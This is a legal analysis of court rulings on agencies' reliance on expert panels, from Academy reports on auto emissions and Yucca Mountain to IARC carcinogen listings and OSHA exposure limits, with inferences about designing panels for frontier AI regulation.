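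Leventhal called the Academy's conclusion a "necessary but not sufficient condition" of a delay. EPA could form its own view, especially on matters mixed with policy or law. But it could not reverse the Academy's conclusion by revising or adding assumptions unless it gave reasons, such as later research, for finding the result reliable. The court sent the case back for a new decision within 60 days. It did not grant the delay itself because EPA had not yet decided whether the companies had acted in good faith or whether a delay served the public interest.

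The Academy's study also weakened EPA's case by estimating that a one-year delay would have only a small effect on total emissions, because the 1974 standards already required large cuts. The court weighed this against the danger to an industry that supported about one American job in seven. It concluded that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one, so it required EPA to show that its method was reliable. The ruling rested on this imbalance and on the companies' own tests, which pointed the same way as the Academy, so it does not establish that panels generally prevail over agencies. A court might be more sympathetic to an agency that overrode a panel's reassurance to prevent a much larger harm, though the opinion does not say so.

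Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but thought that judges should stay out of the technical dispute. He admitted he did not know enough about "dynamometer extrapolations" and the like to say whether EPA's statistics were valid, and he wanted the court to require better procedures, including some cross-examination. The Supreme Court largely ruled out that approach five years later in *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978), which stopped courts from requiring procedures beyond those in the APA. Bazelon's worry about competence was reasonable, but the Academy's report eased the problem by giving the judges a figure to compare with EPA's. They could not have worked out a deterioration factor themselves, but they could ask why EPA's was about a third of the Academy's.

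### Yucca Mountain and the million-year hazard

In the Energy Policy Act of 1992, Congress gave the Academy a stronger role. The government was planning to bury up to 70,000 metric tons of radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Section 801 required EPA to commission a study from the Academy and then set radiation standards for the site "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's findings and recommendations. EPA had one year from receiving them to issue the standards.

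The Academy's committee issued its report in 1995, and one member added a dissenting statement. EPA's general standards for nuclear waste covered 10,000 years, and the committee found "no scientific basis" for that limit. It judged that scientists could assess most of the site's physical and geological performance for about a million years, the period over which the rock should remain stable. The danger to people might not peak until tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial. The committee therefore recommended that EPA test compliance at the time of peak risk, whenever that occurred within the stable period.

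EPA issued its rule in 2001, about five years late. It capped the dose to a hypothetical person living near the site at 15 millirems a year, but only for 10,000 years. For the period after that, the rule set no limit but required the Energy Department to calculate and publish the peak dose.

EPA acknowledged that the committee had recommended a different period. It argued that computer projections over hundreds of thousands of years were too unreliable to regulate by. It added that other EPA programmes and many foreign ones used 10,000 years, and that a shorter period would focus attention on things people could control, such as the design of the repository. EPA also quoted the committee's own remark that the choice of period had "policy aspects that we have not addressed".

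Nevada and several environmental groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for them on this point in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). The court accepted that "based upon and consistent with" was ambiguous and did not require EPA to copy the Academy. Under *Chevron*, which was still good law, EPA's reading only had to be reasonable. The court found that it was not, because it would require "based upon" to mean "in disregard of". The committee's remark about policy did not allow EPA to do the opposite of what the committee had clearly recommended. Publishing the peak dose did not help EPA's case either, because no limit applied to that dose.

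The court said that it might have seen the matter very differently if EPA had started from peak risk and then adjusted for policy concerns that the Academy had not considered. So EPA's reasons may have been sound, but EPA used them to replace the Academy's recommendation when the statute allowed it only to adapt it.

The judges vacated only the 10,000-year period, both in EPA's rule and in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing rules that had adopted it. They told EPA to write a standard consistent with the report or ask Congress for permission to depart from it. In 2008 EPA extended the dose limit to a million years but raised it to 100 millirems a year after the first 10,000 years. This looks like the kind of adjustment the court had in mind.

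On other points, the report left EPA free to choose or even helped its case. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected to a separate limit on radioactivity in groundwater. The committee had neither recommended such a limit nor advised against it, so the D.C. Circuit found that the limit did not contradict the report. The Academy sharply criticised the limit in a letter during the comment period, but the court held that the letter did not bind EPA because Congress had given force only to the findings and recommendations in the commissioned study.

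EPA also relied on the Academy when it decided where its hypothetical resident would live. The committee had advised EPA to assume that current conditions would continue, since nobody can predict how people will live thousands of years from now. EPA therefore reasoned that farmers would not settle closer than about 18 kilometres south of the repository, because groundwater any closer is too deep to pump for irrigation. The judges called the assumption "odd", but Nevada had not challenged it, and they upheld the location.

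An agency in EPA's position would probably do no better after *Loper Bright*, since EPA lost even when the court was willing to defer to its reading of the statute.

### The climate report that pointed both ways

The climate case began in 1999, when 19 private organisations asked EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. While EPA was taking comments, the White House asked the National Research Council where climate science was most and least certain. In a 2001 report, the Council found that human activities were adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere and causing temperatures to rise. But it said that a causal link between the gases and the climate changes of the 20th century "cannot be unequivocally established", because the climate varies so much naturally and the history of other influences on it was uncertain.

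EPA rejected the petition in 2003. It argued that the Clean Air Act did not cover greenhouse gases and that, even if it did, regulating them would be unwise at that time. On the second point, EPA gave controlling importance to the Council's sentence about the causal link. It also cited policy reasons, including that voluntary programmes already existed and that regulation might make it harder for the president to negotiate with developing countries.

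In *Massachusetts et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency et al* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against EPA by five votes to four. It held that EPA could decline to judge endangerment under section 202(a)(1) because of scientific uncertainty only if the uncertainty was "so profound that it precludes EPA from making a reasoned judgment", and that EPA then had to say so. The majority considered it irrelevant that EPA preferred to wait because of "some residual uncertainty". It also set aside EPA's policy reasons for not regulating, which had nothing to do with whether greenhouse gases affect the climate. The Court required EPA to base its reasons on the statute but did not order it to find endangerment.

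Justice Antonin Scalia replied in dissent that EPA had already done what the majority asked, and that he could not "conceive of what else the Court would like EPA to say". He reproduced several paragraphs in which EPA quoted the Council. According to those paragraphs, the warming seen so far was "suggestive" of a link but not proof, estimates of future warming were "tentative", and the understanding of how climate affects health was "in its infancy".

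The majority answered in passing that EPA had listed many uncertainties but had concluded from them only that regulation would not be "effective or appropriate" yet. EPA never said that the uncertainties prevented it from judging whether the gases were dangerous. Scalia's objection does show that the test depends partly on wording, since EPA could have added such a statement. But EPA would then have had to defend it against the Council's main finding that human emissions were causing temperatures to rise. Earlier in the opinion, the Supreme Court had also used the report against EPA, as evidence of the harm that gave Massachusetts the right to sue.

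EPA lost because it had quoted the Council's doubts without using them to answer the statutory question, not because it disagreed with the Council. Section 202(a)(1) did not require it to agree. EPA answered the question in 2009, citing other Council reports in favour of regulation, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that answer under the same section.

### Giving a panel a role in an AI statute

Congress could choose any of these arrangements for frontier AI, or a milder one modeled on the Clean Air Act's process for setting air quality standards. As the D.C. Circuit (2002) described it in *American Trucking Associations v. EPA*, the act creates a committee of seven, including at least one member of the National Academy of Sciences, a physician and a representative of state air pollution agencies. The committee periodically reviews the standards and advises EPA on whether to change them. Section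 307(d) requires EPA to explain any important difference between a proposed standard and the recommendations of the committee or the Academy, which is close to what Leventhal demanded in 1973.

No AI statute uses any of these models, so the wording below is only illustrative, and the last column infers from the decided cases.

| Role of the panel | What Congress could write | What the agency could do if it disagreed |
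|---|---|---|
| Binding | The agency shall set safety standards for frontier AI based upon and consistent with the panel's findings and recommendations | Adjust for policy concerns that the panel did not consider, but not reject a recommendation without new legislation |
| Something to consider | The agency shall consider the panel's latest report and explain any important difference from it | Depart from the report, with reasons that address the panel's evidence and methods |
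| Not mentioned | The agency shall set standards for AI models that in its judgment may reasonably be anticipated to endanger the public | Give the report as much weight as the evidence justifies, but still answer the statutory question |

A binding panel offers the most protection against an agency that dislikes the science, but it is slow. Congress passed the Yucca Mountain provision in 1992, and when the court struck down part of the resulting rule in 2004, the only Academy findings with legal force were still those from 1995. Their age mattered little for rock that will be stable for a million years, but AI models change within months. Congress could bind the agency to each new edition of a report, but that would give legal force to conclusions not yet written. It would also strengthen the objection that Congress had handed government power to outsiders, particularly if the panel was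 international. The negotiators of the 1992 act limited that problem by stating that the Academy would give expert guidance while EPA kept the authority to set the standards.

A binding clause would also achieve little if the panel described the evidence but made no recommendations. The agency could not contradict the findings, but it would be as free to choose the requirements as EPA was with groundwater.

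For AI, it seems better to require the agency to consider the report and explain any departure from it. The agency could respond to new evidence without waiting for the panel or Congress, and a court could still check whether it had dealt with the panel's reasoning. Congress could also copy the car emissions law and make one technical finding a condition of one decision. For example, it could let the agency postpone a required safeguard for a year only if the panel had not found the safeguard already feasible. That would give the panel a narrow question that experts can answer and leave the agency to judge the public interest.

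A law that names no expert panel would be the easiest to pass, because Congress would not have to choose one. Under such a law, or under a general safety statute that mentions no panel, an agency could rely on an AI assessment as evidence, but a later administration could give the same assessment much less weight if it explained why. EPA declined to make an endangerment finding for greenhouse gases in 2003, made one in 2009 and rescinded it in 2026, all under the same section of the Clean Air Act.

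## What legal weight do IARC's cancer classifications carry?

An IARC classification has legal force only if a statute or an agency gives it some. It has a great deal in California, where an IARC finding can put a chemical on an official list of carcinogens even if the state's own scientists disagree. When the federal government limited silica dust in workplaces, IARC's classification was only one source among many.

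### Rules that adopt IARC's findings automatically

The Yucca Mountain law made EPA follow the Academy's findings but left EPA to write the standard. California voters gave IARC a more direct role in 1986 by passing Proposition 65, which requires the state to keep a public list of substances "known to the state to cause cancer" or reproductive harm. Twelve months after a chemical is listed, businesses with ten or more employees must warn people before knowingly exposing them to it. Eight months later, they must also stop discharging it into sources of drinking water. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $2,500 a day, and private citizens can sue to enforce the law.

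One of several ways a chemical can reach the list is through the state's Labor Code, which identifies as hazardous those substances "listed as human or animal carcinogens" by IARC. The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), which keeps the list, regards these listings as "ministerial", meaning it has no discretion. When it proposed in 2015 to list glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, it told the public that it could not consider arguments about the weight or quality of IARC's evidence and would not respond to them. A federal agency that said this in an ordinary rulemaking would probably lose in court, because it has to answer significant comments.

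The Labor Code also refers to a federal rule, the Hazard Communication Standard, which requires employers and chemical manufacturers to tell workers about dangerous substances. Under the version that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1983, companies had to treat an IARC monograph as establishing that a chemical was "a carcinogen or potential carcinogen" for this purpose. OSHA rewrote the standard in 2012 so that IARC's findings no longer determine how a chemical is classified. Manufacturers now weigh the evidence under OSHA's criteria, although they may rely on IARC's classification instead. A chemical's safety data sheet must still disclose whether IARC has found it to be a potential carcinogen.

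Proposition 65 does not require a business to warn people about a listed chemical if the business can show that exposure at the level in question poses "no significant risk", which means no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. IARC thus decides whether a chemical is a hazard, but the exemption depends on the risk at a given level of exposure. The business bears the burden of proof, and the chemical stays on the list even if the business meets it.

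### Why the glyphosate listing survived

IARC classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" (Group 2A) in 2015. Its 17-member working group found limited evidence of cancer in humans and sufficient evidence in animals. OEHHA had reviewed the chemical in 1997 and 2007 and found no evidence that it caused cancer. Monsanto said OEHHA had considered the four animal studies on which IARC based its finding, or summaries of them. Monsanto sued, arguing that California had unlawfully delegated lawmaking to a foreign body that does not answer to the state's voters.

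The state court of appeal rejected this in *Monsanto Company v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment* (2018). The trial court had dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, so the appeal judges assumed Monsanto's factual claims were true and asked whether it could win on those facts.

Under California law, legislators may not leave a fundamental policy decision to others, but they may let others settle the facts on which a law depends if they give adequate direction and there are safeguards against abuse. The California Court of Appeal held that the voters had made the policy decision themselves when they chose to be warned about carcinogens, and that deciding which chemicals cause cancer was a factual detail of carrying out that policy. Monsanto cited cases in which courts had refused to let private groups' model building codes become law automatically. The court answered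 that a new building code contains new duties, whereas IARC only adds an item to a list whose legal consequences the voters had already fixed.

Monsanto also complained that IARC had in effect vetoed the state's own scientists. But voters had created several alternative routes to the list because they distrusted state agencies, so one body's finding was meant to be enough even when another disagreed.

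The main safeguard the court relied on was the "no significant risk" exemption, which lets a business avoid penalties if IARC has made a mistake. The court added that IARC had an incentive to be careful because its reputation and funding depend on other scientists accepting its work. Monsanto had alleged conflicts of interest and loose procedures in the glyphosate working group. The court considered this irrelevant because the law's safeguards would protect businesses even if the allegations were true.

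OEHHA argued that there was no delegation, because IARC makes its findings independently of Proposition 65. The court did not accept this, saying that determining a fact on which a law depends is itself a form of legislative power. It therefore went on to examine the safeguards.

In its *Petition for Review* to the California Supreme Court, Monsanto argued that the lower court had contradicted itself by treating IARC's work as fact-finding when it considered delegation and as quasi-legislative when it denied Monsanto a hearing. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a finding that glyphosate causes cancer applies to everyone who sells it, and so resembles legislation more than a decision about one company's conduct.

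Monsanto's argument about accountability was stronger. IARC's working group consists of scientists serving as individuals, and no government can reverse their classification. OEHHA has no substantive role in these listings, and Proposition 65 exempts them from California's administrative procedure law, so a judge has no agency reasoning to examine. The only remedy for a doubtful classification seems to be persuading IARC to change it. OEHHA said that Monsanto could petition OEHHA to reconsider the listing if IARC revised the classification. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Monsanto Co. v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment* (2018) records that the California Supreme Court declined to hear the case in August 2018.

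In *Coalition for Responsible Regulation*, EPA defeated a similar argument by showing that it had used its own judgment. OEHHA had used none, but it won because a law told it to follow IARC and included a safeguard at the enforcement stage. The OEHHA ruling interprets California's constitution and does not bind federal courts. It also does not support a federal agency that decides on its own to adopt whatever a panel concludes.

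### When "possibly carcinogenic" was not enough

Glyphosate qualified for the list because IARC had found sufficient evidence of cancer in animals. OEHHA had less success with styrene, used to make plastics and rubber, and vinyl acetate, used in paints and glues. In 2009 it proposed to list both solely because IARC had put them in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic". A styrene trade association and Celanese, a leading producer of vinyl acetate, sued and won, first in the trial court and then in the California Court of Appeal's *Styrene v. Ofc. of Environ. Health Hazard* (2012).

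The text of the law seemed to favour OEHHA. Under Proposition 65, the list "shall include" the substances identified in the Labor Code, which included every substance within the scope of the Hazard Communication Standard. At that time, the standard treated an IARC monograph as proof that a chemical was a carcinogen "or potential carcinogen". Read literally, these provisions covered all of Group 2B.

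The court first showed that nobody could accept the literal reading, because it would also list chemicals that the federal standard covers for hazards unrelated to cancer or reproduction. Even OEHHA did not want that, so the court turned to what the voters had intended.

The judges relied on the word "known". The official ballot pamphlet had told voters in 1986 that the law concerned chemicals "scientifically known--not merely suspected, but known" to cause cancer or birth defects, and that chemicals that were "only suspect" were not included. The judges concluded that the reference to the Labor Code could not extend the list beyond that purpose.

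The court then had to decide how much evidence makes a chemical "known" to cause cancer. In a 1989 case, *AFL-CIO v. Deukmejian*, both sides had agreed that "known" meant the same as IARC's term "sufficient evidence", and the same court had held that sufficient evidence in animals was enough. OEHHA argued that the 1989 ruling required it to list all of Group 2B. The court admitted that in 1989 it had assumed every chemical in the group had sufficient animal evidence. But IARC can put a chemical in Group 2B when the evidence is less than sufficient in both humans and animals, as it did with styrene and vinyl acetate. Neither was "known" to cause cancer, so OEHHA could not list either one on IARC's finding alone.

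OEHHA asked the judges to defer to its reading of the law, but they gave that reading little weight because the agency's practice had changed over the years and it had never adopted a regulation on the point. They also reasoned that OEHHA might be better than a court at judging whether a chemical causes cancer, but had no such advantage in deciding whether the statute required a known cause or a possible one. *Loper Bright* later applied the same distinction between scientific and legal questions to federal agencies.

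The table applies the court's test to the chemicals in both cases and to another kind of Group 2B chemical that the court discussed.

| Chemical | IARC group | Evidence in humans | Evidence in animals | Enough for a listing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glyphosate (2015) | 2A | Limited | Sufficient | Yes |
| Styrene (2002) | 2B | Limited | Limited | No |
| Vinyl acetate (1995) | 2B | Inadequate | Limited | No |
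| A 2B chemical with good animal data | 2B | Inadequate | Sufficient | Yes |

The last row shows that the word "possibly" did not decide the case. Two chemicals can share a label even if only one meets the legal standard, because the label summarises several kinds of evidence and only some of them count under the statute. The court relied on its own earlier ruling about a federal list of toxic chemicals. EPA could add a chemical to that list under a broader standard than California's, but OEHHA could still use the listing if EPA's record showed that the chemical met the state's standard.

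The California Court of Appeal used similar reasoning again in *American Chemistry Council v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment* (2020), which concerned bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics. A federal expert report had concluded that the chemical could "possibly" harm human reproduction or development, but had also found clear evidence of developmental harm in laboratory animals at high doses. The court rejected the industry's challenge to the chemical's listing. An agency that cites a hedged conclusion is thus in a better position if it also identifies the firmer finding that supports it.

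The ruling against OEHHA delayed the listing of styrene by several years but did not prevent it. In a notice, *Regarding Certain IARC (International Agency For Research On Cancer) 2B Chemicals*, the agency dropped vinyl acetate, marine diesel fuel and some herbicides from consideration under the Labor Code. It proposed styrene again, this time citing the National Toxicology Program, a federal body that had found sufficient evidence in animals. The trade association challenged that proposal too, and OEHHA withdrew it. In 2015 the agency tried again under a different part of Proposition 65, and styrene joined the list in April 2016, as JD Supra reported. Two years later, IARC moved styrene up to Group 2A.

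How much the styrene case matters elsewhere depends on the statute. "Known to cause cancer" is a demanding standard, whereas the Clean Air Act lets EPA act on harm it can "reasonably" anticipate. By inference, a panel's hedges would be much more damaging under an AI law that covered only known dangers than under one that covered foreseeable dangers.

### The glyphosate warning and the First Amendment

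Once glyphosate was on the list, businesses had to warn people about it. This raised a separate question under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies say things. In the Ninth Circuit's *NAWG v. Bonta* (2023), the National Association of Wheat Growers, Monsanto and other businesses argued that the warning forced them to say something they believed was false. Two of the three judges agreed and barred California from requiring it.

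The government can fairly easily require a business to disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". Otherwise the requirement must pass intermediate scrutiny, meaning it must directly advance a substantial public interest and burden speech no more than necessary. The Ninth Circuit found that the usual wording of California's warning for glyphosate, "known to cause cancer", was misleading because "known" has a technical legal meaning that shoppers would not guess. California then offered a longer version that explained IARC's classification and mentioned EPA's contrary view. The majority rejected this too because its overall message was still that glyphosate is unsafe, a claim the majority considered "at best disputed".

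Both sides agreed that there was no scientific consensus that glyphosate causes cancer. EPA, California's own regulators and several foreign ones had found no cancer hazard. Nobody had found a cancer risk at real-world exposures, and IARC does not assess that risk. ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that Businesses Have First Amendment Rights* quotes the judges' view that a warning about a hazard "not 'known' to more than a small subset of the scientific community" did little to protect public health. California could also spread the message itself instead of making sellers do it.

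According to the opinion, EPA complained in 2018 that IARC had considered only some of the studies that EPA had used, and had counted genetic tests on worms, fish and reptiles. EPA also said that IARC's publications had no external peer review and that its meetings lacked transparency. Some of these complaints stem from IARC's rules, which generally limit it to public data, while pesticide regulators also receive unpublished studies from manufacturers. But the complaints also show that even a government agency can later use a panel's closed procedures against it.

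Judge Mary Schroeder dissented because she thought the majority should have asked whether each statement in the new warning was accurate instead of judging its overall message. NRDC (2021), an environmental group, had argued in a brief to the court that if controversy is enough to defeat a warning, companies have a reason to manufacture doubt. That is a serious problem with the test, though the disagreement over glyphosate came from regulators around the world as well as the manufacturer. The group also argued that EPA and IARC did not really conflict because they were answering different questions. The difference between hazard and risk explains only part of the dispute, since EPA denied that there was any hazard.

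Scientific disagreement counts for much less when a court reviews a rulemaking record than it did in the First Amendment case, where California had to justify the warning and the disagreement was the main obstacle. In record review, the agency may choose between competing experts if it explains its choice, and a challenger has to show that the choice was unreasonable. In 2022, a year before California lost the warning case, the Ninth Circuit reviewed EPA's conclusion that glyphosate was "not likely" to cause cancer. Many regulators shared that conclusion, but the court set it aside for lack of substantial evidence because EPA had not followed its own guidelines for assessing cancer.

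The warning case therefore matters for rules that compel speech, but it does not bar agencies from relying on IARC when others disagree. In May 2025 a federal district court in California barred Proposition 65 warnings about acrylamide in food on similar grounds. The chemical forms when people fry or bake starchy foods, and IARC had put it in Group 2A in 1994. By inference, a rule requiring AI companies to publish a panel's disputed opinions about their models would face the compelled-speech test as well as ordinary review, while a rule requiring them to test the models would mostly avoid that test.

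### Who decides what a pesticide label says

According to the ABA Journal, IARC's classification also led more than 100,000 people with cancer, or their families, to sue Monsanto for failing to warn them, and Monsanto's owner, Bayer, has spent about $11 billion on settlements. One plaintiff, John Durnell, won $1.25 million from a Missouri jury after saying that about 20 years of using Roundup had given him non-Hodgkin's lymphoma.

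The US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 against Durnell in June 2026. Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that the federal pesticide law forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and Monsanto could not change the label without EPA's permission. A state-law duty to add a warning therefore differed from the federal requirement, so the federal law displaced it. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that the real federal requirement was the general ban on misleading labels, which a state could enforce in parallel.

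The Court noted that EPA had reviewed glyphosate again in 2017 and 2019, after IARC's finding, and kept its earlier view. The Atlantic Legal Foundation's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell Common Sense Sound Science Prevail at Last* (2026) calls the Missouri verdict a scientific "travesty" as well as a legal one. But the justices decided which government body controls the label, and their reasoning would have led to the same result even if IARC had been right about the science. The ruling implies that where Congress has given a decision to a federal agency and barred the states from adding to it, a state cannot use an outside panel's finding to require something different, so the panel still has to persuade the agency.

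### Silica and the agency's own risk assessment

Agencies can use IARC's work in ordinary rulemaking, as OSHA did in its 2016 rule on silica. Silica dust from cutting stone or concrete can scar workers' lungs and cause cancer. IARC put this kind of dust in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", in 1997 and confirmed the classification in 2012. OSHA cited the classification as evidence of the hazard when it cut the permitted exposure by half in general industry and by 80% in construction and shipyards.

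The classification could not justify a particular limit, however. OSHA must show that workers face a significant risk at the old limit and that the new one would reduce it, as The Synergist's *DC Circuit Court Addresses Silica* (2018) explains. A Group 1 listing establishes that silica can cause cancer but not how many workers would die at a given level of dust. OSHA therefore carried out its own quantitative risk assessment, using studies of exposed workers to estimate how the risk of lung cancer and other diseases rose with the total dust a person had breathed in. Its model assumed no threshold below which silica was safe.

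Industry groups disputed these findings in the D.C. Circuit in *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017). The court rejected all five of their challenges and held that substantial evidence supported OSHA's finding of a significant risk of lung cancer. JD Supra's *Is OSHA's New Silica Rule Dust in the Wind?* notes that the court declined to decide which side of a scientific dispute was right as long as OSHA had enough evidence for its position. OSHA lost only on a union challenge, because it had not adequately explained why it left out some job protections for workers whose doctors advise them to avoid silica.

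The industry challenged OSHA's risk assessment with arguments about thresholds and doses. OSHA could not have answered these by citing IARC's classification, but it was able to respond because its staff had done the calculations and could defend each assumption.

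## When has reliance on an expert panel failed?

In 1989 OSHA tried to regulate 428 substances at once without calculating the risk of each one. It took most of the limits from a list by a group of industrial hygienists, and a court threw out the whole rule. OSHA could later defend its silica limit because its own staff had calculated the risk. Other agencies have had problems because of who was on a panel. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent years in court over the outside work of three scientists on a panel. EPA cited a report by five climate sceptics when it proposed to repeal the endangerment finding, then dropped the report from the final rule.

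### 428 limits in one rule

When Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, it gave OSHA two years to adopt existing federal and "national consensus" standards without hearings or public comment. In 1971, OSHA used this power to set about 425 limits on substances in workplace air. Most came from rules for government contractors, which had copied the 1968 recommendations of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private organisation of specialists from government agencies and universities. ACGIH updated its list every year, but OSHA could change a limit only through a full rulemaking, with a public hearing if anyone asked for one. By 1988, OSHA had issued just 24 rules on individual substances.

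OSHA then tried to catch up in one step. It proposed limits for more than 400 substances, choosing those for which ACGIH recommended a stricter limit than OSHA's or recommended a limit where OSHA had none. OSHA explained that it would need decades to review the chemicals already in use at its old pace. The final rule of January 1989 lowered 212 limits and added 164 new ones, and about 90% of the final limits were identical to ACGIH's. Companies that thought the limits too strict sued, as did the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, which thought them too weak. The Eleventh Circuit struck down the rule in July 1992, in an opinion published on Justia as *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations*.

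OSHA had to meet the same significant-risk test that it later met for silica. The test comes from the Supreme Court's 1980 benzene decision, which gave a one-in-a-thousand chance of death as an example of a risk that a reasonable person might call significant. OSHA must then choose the most protective limit that is technically and economically feasible for each affected industry. The Eleventh Circuit let OSHA combine many substances in one rule and agreed that even severe eye or lung irritation could be material harm, but it held that OSHA had to support each limit with its own evidence.

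Few of them did. For substances that do not cause cancer, OSHA generally summarised some studies and then declared the risk significant, without estimating how likely workers were to fall ill. It did estimate that the whole rule would prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year, but nobody could tell from those totals which of the 428 limits would prevent them. The court gave these examples, among others:

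| Substance | What OSHA relied on | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bismuth telluride | Apparently one animal study, with almost no effects at several times the new limit | Evidence of harm near the limit |
| Ferrovanadium dust | Lung changes at many hundreds of times the new limit | A reason for choosing a limit so much lower |
| Vegetable oil mist | No studies | Any evidence of the risk |
| Vinyl bromide | A model showing 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers even at the new limit | A reason for not going lower, apart from a lack of time and staff |
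| Perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent | Dry cleaners' costs compared with the income of a sector that included barbers and funeral homes | The effect on dry cleaners alone, and any analysis of factories that use the solvent to remove grease |

OSHA answered that scientists had developed few mathematical risk models for substances other than carcinogens. The judges pointed out that OSHA had estimated the benefits of its earlier rules on lead and cotton dust. OSHA had also set some limits well below the exposures at which studies had found harm, to allow for small studies and unusually sensitive workers. The court accepted that an agency may make cautious assumptions if reputable science supports them, but OSHA had not explained how it chose the safety margin for any particular substance.

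The judges considered the hygienists' list a rational way to decide which substances to put in the rule, and they held that OSHA could rely on ACGIH's recommendations and documentation without repeating the research. They could not tell whether OSHA had read the underlying studies or only ACGIH's summaries, and they declined to decide whether it had simply copied the list. But they found that a consultant's recommendations "are not always based on the criteria required by the statute". ACGIH had written that it set some of its limits to protect workers' health and others to protect them from irritation or nuisance. An ACGIH limit therefore did not show that workers faced a significant risk, and ACGIH had no reason to consider whether employers such as dry cleaners could afford to meet it.

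ACGIH had answered a different question from the one OSHA had to answer. This is the main difference from *Coalition for Responsible Regulation*, where the panels had studied nearly the same questions that the statute required EPA to answer.

The court's ruling weakened protection for workers by vacating every limit, including those for carcinogens, for which OSHA had used a model to estimate the risk. The judges delayed the effect of their decision while the government considered an appeal (OSHA, 1993). According to NOAA's *Introduction to Occupational Health*, a federal training page, OSHA went back to enforcing the older limits on 22 March 1993. The judges believed that OSHA had acted with the best of intentions and might be right that no other approach was practical, but they told it to ask Congress for permission.

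Most of the restored limits had themselves come from ACGIH's 1968 list. OSHA could lawfully adopt those because Congress had allowed it to do so for two years, but that permission had expired long before 1989.

### Where advice becomes subdelegation

OSHA had issued the limits itself, and the Eleventh Circuit faulted it for leaving out the findings, not for giving its power away. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did delegate a decision, and it lost in the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), the precedent that the challengers later used against EPA's climate finding.

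Congress had told the FCC to decide which parts of their networks the established local telephone companies must share with competitors, and to consider whether competitors would be "impaired" without access. The FCC provisionally found impairment nationwide for the switches that serve homes and small businesses, and let state regulators decide where that finding should not apply. The states had almost unlimited freedom to define the local market. A company that disagreed with a state could appeal to the FCC, but the FCC did not promise to respond by any date, or at all.

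The FCC argued that it could do this because the statute did not forbid it. The court disagreed. It held that an agency may normally delegate decisions to its staff, because it remains responsible for them, but may not delegate to outside bodies, "private or sovereign", without positive evidence that Congress allowed it. Otherwise the public could not tell whom to hold accountable, and the outside body might pursue goals of its own. Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, credits Judge Stephen Williams, who wrote the opinion, with bringing order to earlier cases that Stephenson had found confusing as a law clerk.

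Williams identified three ways an agency may still rely on outsiders. It may require another body's approval before it grants a permit if the two are reasonably connected, as when the managers of a federal seashore required drivers to get a permit from the neighbouring town first. It may have outsiders collect facts. It may also ask them for advice, including on policy, as long as it makes the final decision. It may not "rubber-stamp" that advice, and a vague claim that it could have overruled the outsiders does not make doing so lawful.

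An assessment normally falls under facts and advice. An agency is most likely to go beyond taking advice when its rule gives legal effect to a panel's future findings. By inference from *U.S. Telecom*, an agency that ordered companies to withdraw any AI model an international panel classed as dangerous would be handing the panel the decision, and the backing of many governments would not help, since the court treated sovereign bodies like private ones. The agency could more safely read the panel's findings, explain which it accepted and write the criteria into its own rule.

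The same opinion leaves some room for agencies to use private expertise in carrying out a rule. The D.C. Circuit discussed an earlier case in which it had allowed a federal board to accept private actuarial societies' examinations in place of its own. The board had supervised the process throughout, and the examinations were only a shortcut to meeting one of its own requirements. An AI regulator might be able to accept outside laboratories' safety tests on the same basis if it set the standard and checked the results.

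### The menthol report and its authors' other work

An agency can face trouble over who advised it even when it makes every finding itself. In 2009 Congress authorised the FDA to regulate tobacco and required it to set up a scientific committee with nine voting members and three non-voting members who represented tobacco companies and growers. The committee's first task was to report on menthol cigarettes, and in 2011 it advised the FDA that removing them from the market would benefit public health. It found that menthol made people more likely to start smoking and less likely to quit, though it had too little evidence to say that a menthol cigarette harms a smoker more than an ordinary one.

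The tobacco companies Lorillard and R.J. Reynolds sued over three of the voting members. All three had financial ties to drug companies that sold quit-smoking products, and they testified for people suing tobacco companies. In June 2010 one was due to appear in 585 pending cases, another in 350 and the third in two. The tobacco law's conflict rule barred only payments from the tobacco industry, so it did not cover this work. But the general ethics laws for government employees also applied to voting members.

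FDA staff had screened the members of the agency's tobacco advisory committee and found no conflict of interest on menthol. A government ethics official had advised that even a complete ban on menthol cigarettes would not necessarily increase demand for products that help smokers quit. In *Lorillard Inc v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, Judge Leon (2014) wrote that this "defies common sense". The committee itself had suggested that many menthol smokers would try to quit if their cigarettes were no longer available. Leon held that the appointments were arbitrary and had tainted the committee's report, barred the FDA from using it, and ordered a new committee. He called the report "at a minimum, suspect, and, at worst, untrustworthy" (quoted in Cormier and Clissold, 2016, *DC Circuit Vacates District Court Regarding TPSAC*).

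The D.C. Circuit set that ruling aside in January 2016 without deciding whether the members had conflicts of interest. In *Lorillard, Inc., et al v. U.S. Food and Drug Admin., et al*, Judge Williams (2016) held that the companies lacked standing because they had not shown an actual or imminent injury. The FDA had not issued a menthol rule and might never do so, and if it did, it only had to consider the report along with public comments and other evidence. The companies also feared that the three members would misuse confidential information and had shaped the report to help their work as witnesses, but they did not offer adequate evidence of harm from either.

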